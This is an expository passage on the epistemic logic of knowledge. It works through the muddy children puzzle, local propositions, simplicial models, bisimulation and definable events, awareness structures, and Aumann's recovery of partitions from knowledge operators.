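Deleting (0,0,0) represents the announcement. Child 3's cell at (0,0,1) shrinks to {(0,0,1)}, so child 3, who sees no mud in that state, now knows $p_3$ there. When all the children answer "No" to the first question, they rule out the three states with exactly one muddy child, because the muddy child would have answered "Yes" in each of them. This leaves (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Child 1's cell at (1,0,1) is now {(1,0,1)}, so $K_1p_1$ is true there. By the same reasoning $K_3p_3$ is also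 true there, so children 1 and 3 answer "Yes" to the second question.

If the father asks his question without first making the announcement, the children never learn whether they are muddy. In each of the eight states, each child's cell contains one state where that child is muddy and one where the child is clean. It is common knowledge in advance that they will all answer "No", so their answers rule out no states, however often he asks.

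At (1,0,1), $p_1$, $p_3$ and $p$ are true and $p_2$ is false throughout. The truth value of $K_1p_1$ changes because it depends on child 1's cell, whereas that of a primitive proposition depends only on the interpretation $\pi$. Deleting states can shrink $V(p_1)$, which loses (1,0,0) after the first round of answers, but $\pi$ does not change at the remaining states.

We can also keep (0,0,0) and remove its links to other states, which is more accurate according to the textbook. This leaves the interpretation unchanged and puts (0,0,0) in a cell of its own for every child. No links lead to it from the other seven states, so formulas have the same truth values at those states as they would if we had deleted (0,0,0).

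Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, defines both deletion and a variant that removes only the links leading to states where the announced formula is false. Under the variant, the link from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0) remains, and at (0,0,0) child 1 considers only (1,0,0) possible. This suits the case where the father is lying and the children believe him, since each clean child sees no mud and wrongly concludes that they are the muddy one.

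These definitions assume that the announcement does not change the facts. If a child wiped their forehead while the father was speaking, we would have to change the interpretation too. Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages*, and note that messages in a distributed computer system may change facts as well as inform agents about them.

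### Facts that need no letter

The puzzle depends on every child being able to see, but there is no letter for "no child is blind" because the partitions already encode this assumption. If it were common knowledge that child 1 was blind, child 1 could not tell any of the eight states apart and would have a single cell, $S$. Then $K_1p_3$ would be false at (1,0,1), even though all four letters would still correspond to the same events.

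We could add a letter $q$ for "no child is blind", with $V(q) = S$. But $q$ would be true at every state, so it would not help distinguish between states. The textbook advises leaving out a fact if it has no bearing on the problem, such as whether child 1 is a girl, or if it is common knowledge. The children's honesty and intelligence are also common knowledge, so they have no letters either.

*Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (van Ditmarsch, Goubault and colleagues, 2020) uses "redundant" more narrowly, for a letter that is true at every state, false at every state, or true at exactly the same states as another letter. By this definition $q$ is redundant, but $p$ becomes redundant only when the father's announcement removes (0,0,0) and makes $p$ true at every remaining state.

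No agent in the model can doubt a fact that is built into it. Suppose that children 2 and 3 are unsure whether child 1 can see. We then need two versions of each of the eight states, one where child 1 can see and one where child 1 is blind, and a proposition letter to distinguish them. Child 1 has five cells: the four original pairs where child 1 can see, and one cell of the eight states where child 1 is blind. Child 2 has four cells of four states each, because child 2 is unsure about both $x_2$ and child 1's eyesight. Child 3's cells are similar.

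### Local propositions

Children 2 and 3 can always see whether child 1 is muddy. A primitive proposition $p$ is *local* to agent $i$ if it has the same truth value at any two states that $i$ cannot tell apart. There are two other ways to express this condition, one with events and one with formulas. The following are equivalent:

1. $p$ is local to agent $i$.
2. $V(p)$ is a union of $i$'s cells.
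3. $K_ip \vee K_i\neg p$ is true at every state.

*From 1 to 2.* If $s$ is in $V(p)$, then $p$ is true at $s$, and by locality it is true throughout $P_i(s)$. So $V(p)$ contains the whole cell of each of its members, and it is the union of these cells. (If $p$ is false everywhere, $V(p)$ is the union of no cells.)

Statement 2 implies statement 3. Since $V(p)$ is a union of cells and cells do not overlap, $P_i(s)$ lies either entirely inside $V(p)$ or entirely outside it. If it lies inside, $K_ip$ is true at $s$, and if it lies outside, $K_i\neg p$ is true at $s$.

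To show that 3 implies 1, suppose $i$ cannot tell $s$ from $t$. If $K_ip$ is true at $s$, then $p$ is true at both states, and if $K_i\neg p$ is true at $s$, then $p$ is false at both.

Under the second condition, a letter local to an agent with $m$ cells can denote any of $2^m$ events. For child 1 in the eight-state model, that is 16 of the 256 events.

A letter can describe an agent without being local to that agent. In the puzzle, $p_1$ is local to children 2 and 3 but not to child 1. Suppose instead that $x_i$ is a number that only person $i$ has seen, and keep the same eight states and the same events for $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Person 1's cells are then the four states with $x_1 = 0$ and the four with $x_1 = 1$, so $p_1$ is local only to person 1. A letter can also be local to no one, as $p$ is before the announcement, because each child's partition puts (0,0,0), where $p$ is false,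 in a cell with a state where $p$ is true. Once the announcement removes (0,0,0), $p$ is local to all three children.

Su, Sattar and colleagues, in *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, do the reverse and use letters to define the partitions. They start with background formulas and a set of "observable" letters for each agent. The states are the truth assignments that satisfy the background formulas, and an agent cannot tell two states apart if they agree on all of the agent's observable letters. These letters are therefore local to the agent.

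In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob a message and Bob sends back an acknowledgement. Let $s_A$ mean that Alice has sent the message, $r_B$ that Bob has received it, $s_B$ that Bob has sent the acknowledgement, and $r_A$ that Alice has received it. Alice observes $s_A$ and $r_A$, and Bob observes $r_B$ and $s_B$. The background formulas are $r_B \Rightarrow s_A$, $s_B \Rightarrow r_B$ and $r_A \Rightarrow s_B$. Only five of the sixteen truth assignments satisfy all three:

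| State | True letters | What Alice has done | What Bob has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | $s_A$ | sent the message | nothing |
| 2 | $s_A, r_B$ | sent the message | received the message |
| 3 | $s_A, r_B, s_B$ | sent the message | received it and replied |
| 4 | $s_A, r_B, s_B, r_A$ | sent it and received the reply | received it and replied |

Alice's cells are {0}, {1,2,3} and {4}, and Bob's are {0,1}, {2} and {3,4}. The event of $r_B$ is {2,3,4}, and {4} is Alice's only cell inside it. So Alice knows that Bob has the message only once she has received the acknowledgement. Bob never knows that she has it, because none of his cells lies inside {4}.

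This method can describe a large model briefly. The muddy children puzzle needs no background formulas at first, and child 1's observable letters are $p_2$ and $p_3$. However, as in Kripke's 1959 models, no two states can have the same label, so we sometimes have to add letters to distinguish states.

### Global states made of local states

Computer scientists often think of a state as a combination of local states, one for each agent. An agent's local state contains all the information the agent has, such as the contents of a computer's memory. In the table, "sent the message" is one of Alice's local states. Alice and Bob each have three, and five of the nine combinations can occur.

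*Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, 2018) defines a global state as a tuple $(l_e, l_1, \dots, l_n)$, where $l_e$ is the state of the environment and $l_i$ is agent $i$'s local state. A set of global states together with an interpretation is an *interpreted system*. Agent $i$ cannot tell two global states apart exactly when $l_i$ is the same in both, so every interpreted system gives a Kripke structure in which each agent's indistinguishability relation partitions the global states. A primitive proposition that depends only on $l_i$ is local to agent $i$. Propositions about the environment or about several agents at once might not be local to any agent.

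Simplicial models are a geometric version of the same idea, with a point, or vertex, for each agent's local state. A global state is an edge for two agents, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four, and its vertices are the agents' local states. Two triangles share a vertex if one agent has the same local state in both, so that agent cannot tell the two global states apart. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues draw the muddy children this way, with eight triangles and twelve points, one for each view a child can have of the other two. Each point belongs to two triangles. In the version where each person sees only their own number, there are six points, and the eight triangles form an octahedron.

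Many of these models attach letters to the points instead of the triangles. Each letter then belongs to one agent, whose local state determines whether it is true. The letter $p$ of the muddy children cannot be attached to a point, because no child's local state determines its truth before the announcement. We can leave it out, since $p_1 \vee p_2 \vee p_3$ is true in the same worlds.

### Which Kripke structures match simplicial models

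A simplicial model with letters on its points corresponds to a Kripke structure that is *proper* and in which every letter is local to some agent. A structure is proper if, for any two different states, at least one agent can tell them apart. Properness is necessary because two states that no agent can tell apart would consist of the same local states, so they would be the same triangle. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give translations in both directions that preserve the truth of every formula.

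Bjorndahl and Sink (2025), in *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, attach the letters to the triangles instead, so a letter can stand for any set of triangles. They then need only the second condition, and they prove that it does not limit which formulas can be true together, because every Kripke structure has a proper counterpart that satisfies the same formulas.

Suppose a coin has landed under a cup. The structure has two states, heads and tails, and is not proper because neither of two agents can tell them apart. Bjorndahl and Sink make as many copies of a finite structure as it has states. Agent 2's cells stay within each copy, but agent 1's run diagonally across the copies. Here, the first copy contains $a$ (heads) and $d$ (tails), and the second contains $c$ (heads) and $b$ (tails). Agent 2's cells are $\{a,d\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, and agent 1's are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$.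 Every cell still contains one heads state and one tails state, so neither agent ever knows how the coin landed. But the new structure is proper, because no two states share a cell for both agents.

This four-state model is the one that separated the two definitions of distributed knowledge. By the intersection definition, "heads" is distributed knowledge at $a$ in this model, but it never is in the original coin structure. Bjorndahl and Sink's theorem, which is about formulas built with the individual operators $K_i$, therefore does not extend to $D_G$. The method also requires at least two agents, since a single agent in a proper structure knows everything.

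So we lose little by requiring properness, but locality is a real restriction. "Heads" is not local to either agent in the two-state structure or in the four-state one. Sometimes we can get around this by changing the letters. In the three-state model, agent 1's cells are $\{s,t\}$ and $\{u\}$, and agent 2's are $\{s,u\}$ and $\{t\}$. A letter $p$ with the event $\{t,u\}$ is local to neither agent. Let $q_1$ have the event $\{s,t\}$ and $q_2$ the event $\{t\}$, so that $q_1$ is local to agent 1 and $q_2$ to agent 2. Then $p$ has the same event as $(q_1 \wedge q_2) \vee (\neg q_1 \wedge \neg q_2)$. Conversely, $q_1$ has the same event as $\neg K_1p$, and $q_2$ the same event as $K_2p$, so the change of letters neither adds nor loses information. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use an example of this form and note that the method can't always work. In the two-state coin structure, every local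 letter has the same truth value at both states, so no formula built from local letters can distinguish heads from tails.

### Replacing a letter by a formula

In ordinary epistemic logic, a primitive proposition can stand for any event, so replacing every $p$ in a valid formula with some formula $\psi$ gives another valid formula. For example, since $K_1p \Rightarrow p$ is valid, so is $K_1K_2q \Rightarrow K_2q$. Lomuscio and colleagues list this rule, Uniform Substitution, among the rules of S5 for several agents.

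To prove it, take any structure $M$, and let $M^*$ be the same structure except that the event of $p$ is $[\![\psi]\!]$ as calculated in $M$. Then $\varphi'$ has the same event in $M$ as $\varphi$ has in $M^*$. This holds for $p$ by the choice of $M^*$, for the other letters because their events have not changed, and for longer formulas by induction, because both structures have the same states and partitions. Since $\varphi$ is valid, its event in $M^*$ is $S$, so $\varphi'$ is true at every state of $M$.

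The proof fails if some letters have to be local, because $M^*$ may then break the restriction. Suppose we consider only structures where $s_A$ is local to Alice. Then $K_As_A \vee K_A\neg s_A$ is valid: Alice knows whether she has sent the message. Now replace $s_A$ by $K_Bs_A$:

$$K_AK_Bs_A \vee K_A\neg K_Bs_A$$

This means that Alice knows whether Bob knows that she has sent it. In the five-state model, $K_Bs_A$ is true at exactly states 2, 3 and 4. Alice's cell {1,2,3} contains both states where $K_Bs_A$ is true and a state where it is false, so the new formula is false at states 1, 2 and 3 and, unlike the original formula, is not valid.

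*Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) lists the condition that agents know the values of their own letters as an additional axiom, the Locality axiom. It holds for an agent's own letters but not for formulas in general, so we cannot replace those letters with arbitrary formulas. We can replace one of Alice's letters with any formula whose event is always a union of her cells, because $M^*$ then satisfies the restriction. This includes every formula that begins with $K_A$ and every combination of her own letters using "not" and "and".

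Announcements can also make substitution fail, even when letters may stand for any event. One valid principle in Yamada's system is that a letter is true after an announcement exactly when it was true before. The principle fails if we replace the letter with $p_1 \wedge \neg K_1p_1$, "child 1 is muddy but does not know it". This formula is true at (1,0,1) before anyone speaks, but like "it is sunny but agent 1 does not know it", it becomes false once child 1 hears it.

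## Events without formulas and formulas with the same event

Every formula has exactly one event, but some events correspond to no formula, and many formulas share an event.

### Definable events

An event $E$ is definable in a structure if it is the event $[\![\varphi]\!]$ of some formula $\varphi$. Whether $E$ is definable depends on the interpretation as well as the partitions. In the three-state model, agent 1's cells are $\{s,t\}$ and $\{u\}$, and agent 2's are $\{s,u\}$ and $\{t\}$. Let $p$ be the only primitive proposition.

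Suppose first that $V(p) = S$. Then only $\varnothing$ and $S$ are definable, because $p$ has the event $S$, complements and intersections of $\varnothing$ and $S$ are again $\varnothing$ or $S$, and $\mathbf{K}_i(S) = S$ and $\mathbf{K}_i(\varnothing) = \varnothing$ for both agents. So no formula has the event $\{u\}$, even though agent 1 knows this event at $u$, since $\mathbf{K}_1(\{u\}) = \{u\}$.

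If instead $V(p) = \{s,u\}$, all eight events are definable:

| Event | A formula that defines it |
|---|---|
| ∅ | $p \wedge \neg p$ |
| {s} | $p \wedge \neg K_1p$ |
| {t} | $\neg p$ |
| {u} | $K_1p$ |
| {s,t} | $\neg K_1p$ |
| {s,u} | $p$ |
| {t,u} | $\neg p \vee K_1p$ |
| {s,t,u} | $p \vee \neg p$ |

$V(p)$ could be any of six other events. If $V(p) = \varnothing$, only two events are definable, but any of the other five choices makes all eight definable.

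There is a reason the number is always two or eight here. As Halpern notes, the definable events form an algebra, which is a family of events that contains $S$ and is closed under complement and intersection. If $\varphi$ defines $E$ and $\psi$ defines $F$, then $\neg\varphi$ defines the complement of $E$, and $\varphi \wedge \psi$ defines $E \cap F$. The algebra is also closed under $\mathbf{K}_i$, since $K_i\varphi$ defines $\mathbf{K}_i(E)$. It is the smallest such family that contains the events of the letters, because induction on formulas shows that any such family contains the event of every formula.

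In a finite structure, the minimal non-empty definable events do not overlap, since the intersection of two that did would be a smaller non-empty definable event. Every definable event is a union of these minimal events, so $k$ of them give $2^k$ definable events. In the three-state model, $k$ is 1 or 3.

### States that no formula can separate

Two states with the same label can still satisfy different formulas, as $s$ and $u$ do when $V(p) = \{s,u\}$. For a guarantee that no formula separates two states, their surroundings have to match as well. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define this kind of match, a *bisimulation*, as a non-empty relation between the states of two structures $M$ and $M'$, which may be the same structure. Whenever it pairs $s$ with $s'$, three conditions must hold:

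- $s$ and $s'$ have the same label.
- For every agent $i$ and every $t$ in $P_i(s)$, the relation pairs $t$ with some $t'$ in $P_i(s')$.
- For every agent $i$ and every $t'$ in $P_i(s')$, the relation pairs some $t$ in $P_i(s)$ with $t'$.

Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation pairs them. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas, by induction on the structure of formulas. The first condition covers primitive propositions, and the cases for negation and conjunction are immediate. For knowledge, suppose $s$ and $s'$ are bisimilar and $K_i\varphi$ is true at $s$, and take any $t'$ in $P_i(s')$. By the third condition, some $t$ in $P_i(s)$ is bisimilar to $t'$. Since $\varphi$ is true at $t$, it is true at $t'$ by the induction hypothesis. Hence $K_i\varphi$ is true at $s'$. The second condition gives the other direction.

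When $V(p) = S$ in the three-state model, the relation that pairs every state with every state is a bisimulation, because all states have the same label and no cell is empty. When $V(p) = \{s,u\}$, the states $s$ and $u$ are not bisimilar, because agent 1's cell at $s$ contains $t$, where $p$ is false, but agent 1's cell at $u$ contains no state where $p$ is false.

In finite structures the converse is also true, a result known as the Hennessy–Milner theorem. Suppose $s$ and $s'$ satisfy the same formulas, but some $t$ in $P_i(s)$ differs from each state in $P_i(s')$ on at least one formula. For each $t'$ in $P_i(s')$, choose a formula that is true at $t$ and false at $t'$, and let $\varphi$ be the conjunction of these formulas. Then $\varphi$ is false throughout $P_i(s')$, so $K_i\neg\varphi$ is true at $s'$ but false at $s$, because $\varphi$ is true at $t$. This contradicts the assumption,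 so satisfying the same formulas is a bisimulation.

It follows that an event in a finite structure is definable exactly when, for each state it contains, it also contains every bisimilar state. We can find the bisimilar states without using formulas. We first group the states by label. We then separate two states in the same group whenever some agent's cell at one intersects a group that the same agent's cell at the other does not, and repeat until no group splits. With $V(p) = \{s,u\}$, the first groups are $\{s,u\}$ and $\{t\}$. Agent 1's cell at $s$ intersects $\{t\}$ but agent 1's cell at $u$ does not, so $\{s,u\}$ splits and every state is in its own group.

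The four-state coin structure has fewer definable events, only four of sixteen: $\varnothing$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,d\}$ and $S$. Agent 1's cells are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, agent 2's are $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$, and the coin shows heads at $a$ and $c$. Every cell contains one heads state and one tails state, so states with the same label are bisimilar.

### How definability depends on the language

The state $a$ is also bisimilar to the heads state $h$ of the two-state coin structure, in which neither agent can tell heads from tails. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that bisimilar states agree on formulas with common knowledge but may disagree on distributed knowledge. Here "heads" is distributed knowledge at $a$ but not at $h$. If we put the two structures side by side as one structure with six states, no formula built with $K_1$ and $K_2$ has the event $\{a,c\}$, because such a formula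 would have to be true at $a$ and false at $h$. But $D_Gp$ has exactly this event, so adding an operator to the language can make more events definable. Some logicians consider it a fault that distributed knowledge can differ between bisimilar states, and interpret it only in structures where no two states are bisimilar, which excludes the four-state structure.

Common knowledge does not add definable events to a finite structure. If there are $n$ states, every reachable state is at most $n-1$ steps away, so $C_G\varphi$ has the same event as $E_G^{n-1}\varphi$. But the number of steps needed depends on the structure, and no formula without $C_G$ works for all finite structures. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this with pairs of chains of states that differ only in the truth value of $p$ at the far end. Whether $\neg p$ is common knowledge at the near end depends on that value, but any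 formula without $C_G$ has a fixed depth, so it has the same truth value at the near ends of both chains if they are long enough.

### More events than formulas

If there are countably many letters, there are only countably many formulas, because each formula is a finite string. But an infinite set of states $S$ has uncountably many events, by Cantor's diagonal argument. Given any list of events $E_1, E_2, E_3, \dots$, choose different states $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ and form the event that contains each $s_k$ exactly when $E_k$ does not. This event differs from each $E_k$ at $s_k$, so it is not on the list. Nearly all events on an infinite $S$ are therefore undefinable, even if no two states are bisimilar.

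Undefinable events can be ordinary. Suppose Ann may email Bob about dinner, and each of them answers every email that arrives, including the answers, until one gets lost. In state $n$, they have sent $n$ emails altogether, and the last one, if any, was lost. Ann cannot tell state 1, where her email got lost, from state 2, where it arrived but Bob's answer got lost. Ann's cells are therefore {0}, {1,2}, {3,4} and so on, and Bob's are {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and so on. The only letter, $p$, means that Ann has sent nothing, so it is true only at state 0.

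Each state on its own is a definable event. The formula $p$ defines {0}. "Bob considers $p$ possible" is true at 0 and 1, so adding "and not $p$" gives a formula for {1}. Ann considers state 1 possible at 1 and 2, so excluding state 1 gives a formula for {2}, and so on. By combining these formulas, we can define every finite event and its complement.

We can't define anything else. A formula with at most $k$ nested $K$s has the same truth value at all states after $k$. This holds for $p$, which is false at every state after 0, and negation and conjunction preserve it. If $\varphi$ has the same value at all states after $k$, then $K_i\varphi$ has the same value at all states after $k+1$, because agent $i$'s cells at those states contain only states after $k$. So from some point on, a formula is either always true or always false. The event that Bob sent the last email is {2,4,6,...}, so no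 formula defines it, although it is an infinite union of events that have formulas.

We could add a letter for "Bob sent the last email" to make this event definable, but with countably many letters most events would still be undefinable.

### Different formulas with one event

Conversely, several formulas can have the same event. Some share an event only in a particular structure, as $K_1p$ and $K_1K_2p$ do in the three-state model when $V(p) = \{s,u\}$. Others share an event in every structure, as in Halpern's example of $p$ and $(p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge \neg q)$. If $p$ means "it is sunny" and $q$ means "the trains are running", the second formula means that either it is sunny and the trains are running, or it is sunny and they are not. If $E$ and $F$ are the events of $p$ and $q$, the second formula's event is $(E \cap F) \cup (E \cap (S \setminus F))$, which equals $E$.

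So $K_ip$ and $K_i((p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge \neg q))$ also have the same event, and at each state agent $i$ knows both $p$ and $(p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge \neg q)$ or neither. Replacing the partitions with other possibility relations does not change this, because any function from events to events has only one output for $E$, whichever formula describes it.

A real person may accept $p$ without recognizing that the longer formula is equivalent to it, and may act differently on the two. Halpern mentions a theory of decision-making in which people choose between programs that contain tests, so a choice can depend on how a test is worded.

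Formulas with the same event can differ greatly in length. "Everyone in the group knows", written $E_G$, is definable from the individual $K_i$, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that eliminating it can make a formula exponentially longer. For two agents, the formula $\neg E_G^n\neg p$ has length $2n+3$ by their count, while the shortest equivalent formula using only $K_1$ and $K_2$ has length at least $2^n$. For $n = 10$, these lengths are 23 and at least 1,024.

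### Awareness functions

To let an agent know one of two equivalent formulas and not the other, we have to add something to the model that depends on the formulas themselves. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed three logics for agents with limited reasoning, one of which uses awareness, and they published a fuller version in 1988. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, set out the 1988 definition. An awareness structure is a Kripke structure with an extra function $\mathcal{A}_i$ for each agent. The value $\mathcal{A}_i(s)$ is a set of formulas, those that agent $i$ is aware of at $s$. There are two new operators:

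- $A_i\varphi$ ("agent $i$ is aware of $\varphi$") is true at $s$ if $\varphi$ is in $\mathcal{A}_i(s)$.
- $X_i\varphi$ ("agent $i$ explicitly knows $\varphi$") is true at $s$ if both $A_i\varphi$ and $K_i\varphi$ are true there.

$K_i\varphi$ has the same truth clause as before but now represents *implicit* knowledge. The awareness function filters out of an agent's implicit knowledge every formula that is not in the agent's awareness set.

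Suppose agent 2 in the three-state model is aware only of formulas with at most three symbols, not counting parentheses. Let $V(p) = \{s,u\}$, and let $q$ have any event. Then $K_2p$ and $K_2((p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge \neg q))$ both have the event $\{s,u\}$. $X_2p$ has this event too, but $X_2((p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge \neg q))$ has the event $\varnothing$, because agent 2 is not aware of a formula that long.

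So explicit knowledge is not an operation on events. Such an operation would have to turn $\{s,u\}$ into both $\{s,u\}$ and $\varnothing$. Each formula $X_i\varphi$ still has an event, but to calculate it we need $\varphi$ itself as well as $[\![\varphi]\!]$:

$$[\![X_i\varphi]\!] = \mathbf{K}_i([\![\varphi]\!]) \cap \{s : \varphi \in \mathcal{A}_i(s)\}$$

Explicit knowledge also avoids logical omniscience. An agent can explicitly know $\varphi$ and $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$ without explicitly knowing $\psi$ if $\psi$ is not in the agent's awareness set.

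The definition allows any set of formulas, so a modeller has to decide what awareness means. Halpern and Rêgo mention that it could mean the agent is familiar with all the letters in the formula, or that the agent can compute its truth value within a given time. On the first reading, an agent who is aware of $p$ and $q$ is aware of every formula built from them, and explicitly knows every tautology about them. This reading suits agents who lack a concept but not agents who reason slowly. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) allows finer distinctions, so an agent can be aware of $p_1$ but not of $p_1 \wedge (p_2 \vee \neg p_2)$. It requires an agent's awareness to be the same at all the states the agent considers possible, so agents know what they are aware of.

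According to *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an awareness structure is no harder to construct than an ordinary Kripke structure if awareness depends only on primitive propositions, but may be harder otherwise. The paper also stresses that the structure represents the modeller's view of the situation, so the agents need not be able to see it that way.

A more recent objection is that the awareness filter still counts too much as explicit knowledge. A geometry student who reads a statement in an exam question is aware of it. If the statement follows from what the student has learned, the student explicitly knows it by Fagin and Halpern's definition, even without thinking of the theorem needed to prove it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) uses an example of this kind to argue that awareness and implicit knowledge are necessary but not sufficient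 for explicit knowledge. In its logic, awareness also affects which worlds an agent can distinguish. Its language contains Fagin and Halpern's and is more expressive.

Awareness also changes which states match. *Knowledge, Awareness, and Bisimulation* (2013) compares standard bisimulation with a looser version, awareness bisimulation. After a step along agent $i$'s links, awareness bisimulation compares only the letters that $i$ was aware of before the step. Two structures can then match even if $p$ has different truth values at states reachable only through the links of an agent who is unaware of $p$. This is reasonable for a language of explicit knowledge, because such an agent has no explicit knowledge about $p$ whatever its truth value.

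### Halpern's case for formulas

Halpern raises the objection that if all we do with a formula is turn it into an event, we might as well start with the event. He gives three replies.

First, formulas allow finer distinctions than events do, as with awareness. Halpern thinks an event-based approach arguably can't make these distinctions without bringing formulas back in. Fagin and Halpern's model does bring them in, since $\mathcal{A}_i(s)$ is a set of formulas.

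Formulas also let us describe the same thing in different models. Suppose "agent 1 is rational" corresponds to one event in one partition model and to another event in a second model with the same states but different partitions. We cannot tell from the two sets alone that they are related. A formula for "agent 1 is rational" connects them, and we may be able to prove something about it that holds in every model, for instance that whenever agent 1 is rational, agent 1 knows it. For a simpler example, if we exchange the two agents' partitions in the three-state model with $V(p) = \{s,u\}$, the event of $K_1p$ changes from $\{u\}$ to $\{s,u\}$, but it is still the event that agent 1 knows that it is sunny.

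Game theorists can connect events in different models without an official language. Dieter Balkenborg and Eyal Winter do this with an "epistemic expression", a function that assigns an event to each partition model. But $\varphi$ and $\neg\neg\varphi$ give the same function, so proofs by induction on the structure of formulas still need strings. Halpern's third reply is that formulas make such proofs possible. The form of a formula can also suggest how to prove it. For example, we can often prove a disjunction by considering cases.

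The economist Yossi Feinberg goes further than Halpern and considers formulas more fundamental than events. For Feinberg, we can work with events as long as we can say in words what they mean, which amounts to being able to express them in formulas. On this view, it hardly matters that some events are undefinable. But the emails show that describing an event in words is different from expressing it in a formula, since "Bob sent the last email" is clear in English but has no formula in the language with the single letter $p$.

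The choice of language therefore matters, as Feinberg's own work illustrates. Feinberg studied the common prior assumption, which says that people start from the same probabilities and come to differ only because they receive different information. In finite models, this holds roughly when there is no bet between two agents that both expect to win. Halpern points out that Feinberg's language could not express expected values, so Feinberg had to work hard to find an equivalent condition in formulas. A richer language would have made this straightforward.

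One might still choose a weaker language because it may be more elegant, be easier to reason in, and leave out details that don't matter to the problem. The choice of language also affects which states or structures count as the same, as adding $D_G$ did in the six-state coin structure.

### Halpern's case for events

Nearly twenty years earlier, Halpern had argued that logicians could often do without formulas. This is most plausible when there is one fixed model. To check a computer program, for example, we can work with the model the program generates and don't need to relate its events to those of another model. Probability theory is an even better example, because probabilists start with a space of possible outcomes and have proved a great deal about its events without a formal language. The usual logics of probability can't even express expectation and variance.

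We can keep the axioms when we work with events, since axioms about formulas translate into axioms about events. Proofs are often shorter too. To show that $\mathbf{K}_i(E \cap F) = \mathbf{K}_i(E) \cap \mathbf{K}_i(F)$, we need only observe that a cell lies inside $E \cap F$ exactly when it lies inside both $E$ and $F$. To derive the corresponding equivalence between $K_i(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ and $K_i\varphi \wedge K_i\psi$ from the S5 axioms, we prove the first direction by applying generalization and distribution to each of the tautologies $(\varphi \wedge \psi) \Rightarrow \varphi$ and $(\varphi \wedge \psi) \Rightarrow \psi$. For the other direction, we apply generalization once and distribution twice to $\varphi \Rightarrow (\psi \Rightarrow (\varphi \wedge \psi))$, and then combine the results.

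Some principles about events have no counterpart in formulas. A few involve infinite intersections, but Halpern also gives one that doesn't. It concerns conditionals such as "if $H$ were the case, $E$ would be", whose truth depends on the closest states at which $H$ holds. Suppose that if $H$ were the case, $E_1$ or $E_2$ would be. Then, in a finite model, we can write $H$ as the union of two events $H_1$ and $H_2$ such that if $H_1$ were the case, $E_1$ would be, and if $H_2$ were the case, $E_2$ would be. The language of conditional logic can't express this principle because it has no way to say "there are events such that".

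Halpern's two papers do not contradict each other, as Halpern says in the later one. In the earlier paper, Halpern already recommends formulas when there is no single model in mind. That paper also removes the first mismatch by introducing, for a fixed finite set of states, a language with a symbol for every event and symbols for union, complement and knowledge. Every event is then definable, but the language is specific to that set of states. A sentence about $\{s,u\}$ has no meaning in a model without the states $s$ and $u$, whereas "agent 1 knows that it is sunny" can have a meaning in models with or without them.

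## Knowledge operators on events that no partition produces

In every model so far, we derived $\mathbf{K}_i$ from a partition. We can also start with an operator $\mathbf{K}$ that maps each event $E$ to an event $\mathbf{K}(E)$, read as "the agent knows $E$", and ask whether any partition produces it. One agent is enough for this question, so we drop the subscript. We write $\neg E$ for the complement of $E$.

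### Recovering the partition

Suppose first that every subset of $S$ counts as an event. Aumann asks for three conditions:

- Truth: $\mathbf{K}(E) \subseteq E$.
- Monotonicity: if $E \subseteq F$, then $\mathbf{K}(E) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(F)$.
- Negative introspection: $\neg\mathbf{K}(E) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(\neg\mathbf{K}(E))$.

Any operator that comes from a partition has these properties. Conversely, any operator on all subsets that has them comes from exactly one partition, whose cells are

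$$P(s) = \neg\mathbf{K}(\neg\{s\})$$

This is the set of states at which the agent does not know that the state is not $s$. For agent 1 in the three-state model, $\mathbf{K}_1(\neg\{s\}) = \mathbf{K}_1(\{t,u\}) = \{u\}$, so the formula gives $\{s,t\}$, which is agent 1's cell at $s$.

The proof uses the fixed points of $\mathbf{K}$, the events for which $\mathbf{K}(E) = E$. If $\mathbf{K}$ comes from a partition, these events are the unions of cells.

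1. *Complements of fixed points are fixed points.* By truth, the inclusion in negative introspection is an equality, so $\neg\mathbf{K}(E)$ is always a fixed point. If $\mathbf{K}(E) = E$, this says that $\neg E$ is one. It also follows that $\mathbf{K}(E)$ is a fixed point for every $E$, which is positive introspection, so we don't need to assume that separately.
2. *Unions of fixed points are fixed points, even infinite unions.* Let $U$ be the union of fixed points $E_j$. By monotonicity, $E_j = \mathbf{K}(E_j) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(U)$ for every $j$, so $U \subseteq \mathbf{K}(U)$. Truth gives the reverse. Together with step 1, this covers intersections too.
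3. *$\mathbf{K}(E)$ is the largest fixed point inside $E$.* If $F$ is a fixed point inside $E$, then $F = \mathbf{K}(F) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(E)$.
4. *$P(s)$ is the smallest fixed point that contains $s$.* By step 3, $\mathbf{K}(\neg\{s\})$ is the largest fixed point that does not contain $s$, and $P(s)$ is its complement.
5. *The sets $P(s)$ form a partition.* Suppose $t \in P(s)$. Then $P(t) \subseteq P(s)$ by step 4. If $s$ were outside $P(t)$, the states in $P(s)$ but not in $P(t)$ would form a smaller fixed point containing $s$, which is impossible. So $s \in P(t)$, and $P(s) = P(t)$. Two sets that share a state are therefore equal.
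6. *The partition produces $\mathbf{K}$.* If $s \in \mathbf{K}(E)$, then $P(s) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(E) \subseteq E$ by step 4 and truth. If $P(s) \subseteq E$, then $s \in P(s) = \mathbf{K}(P(s)) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(E)$.

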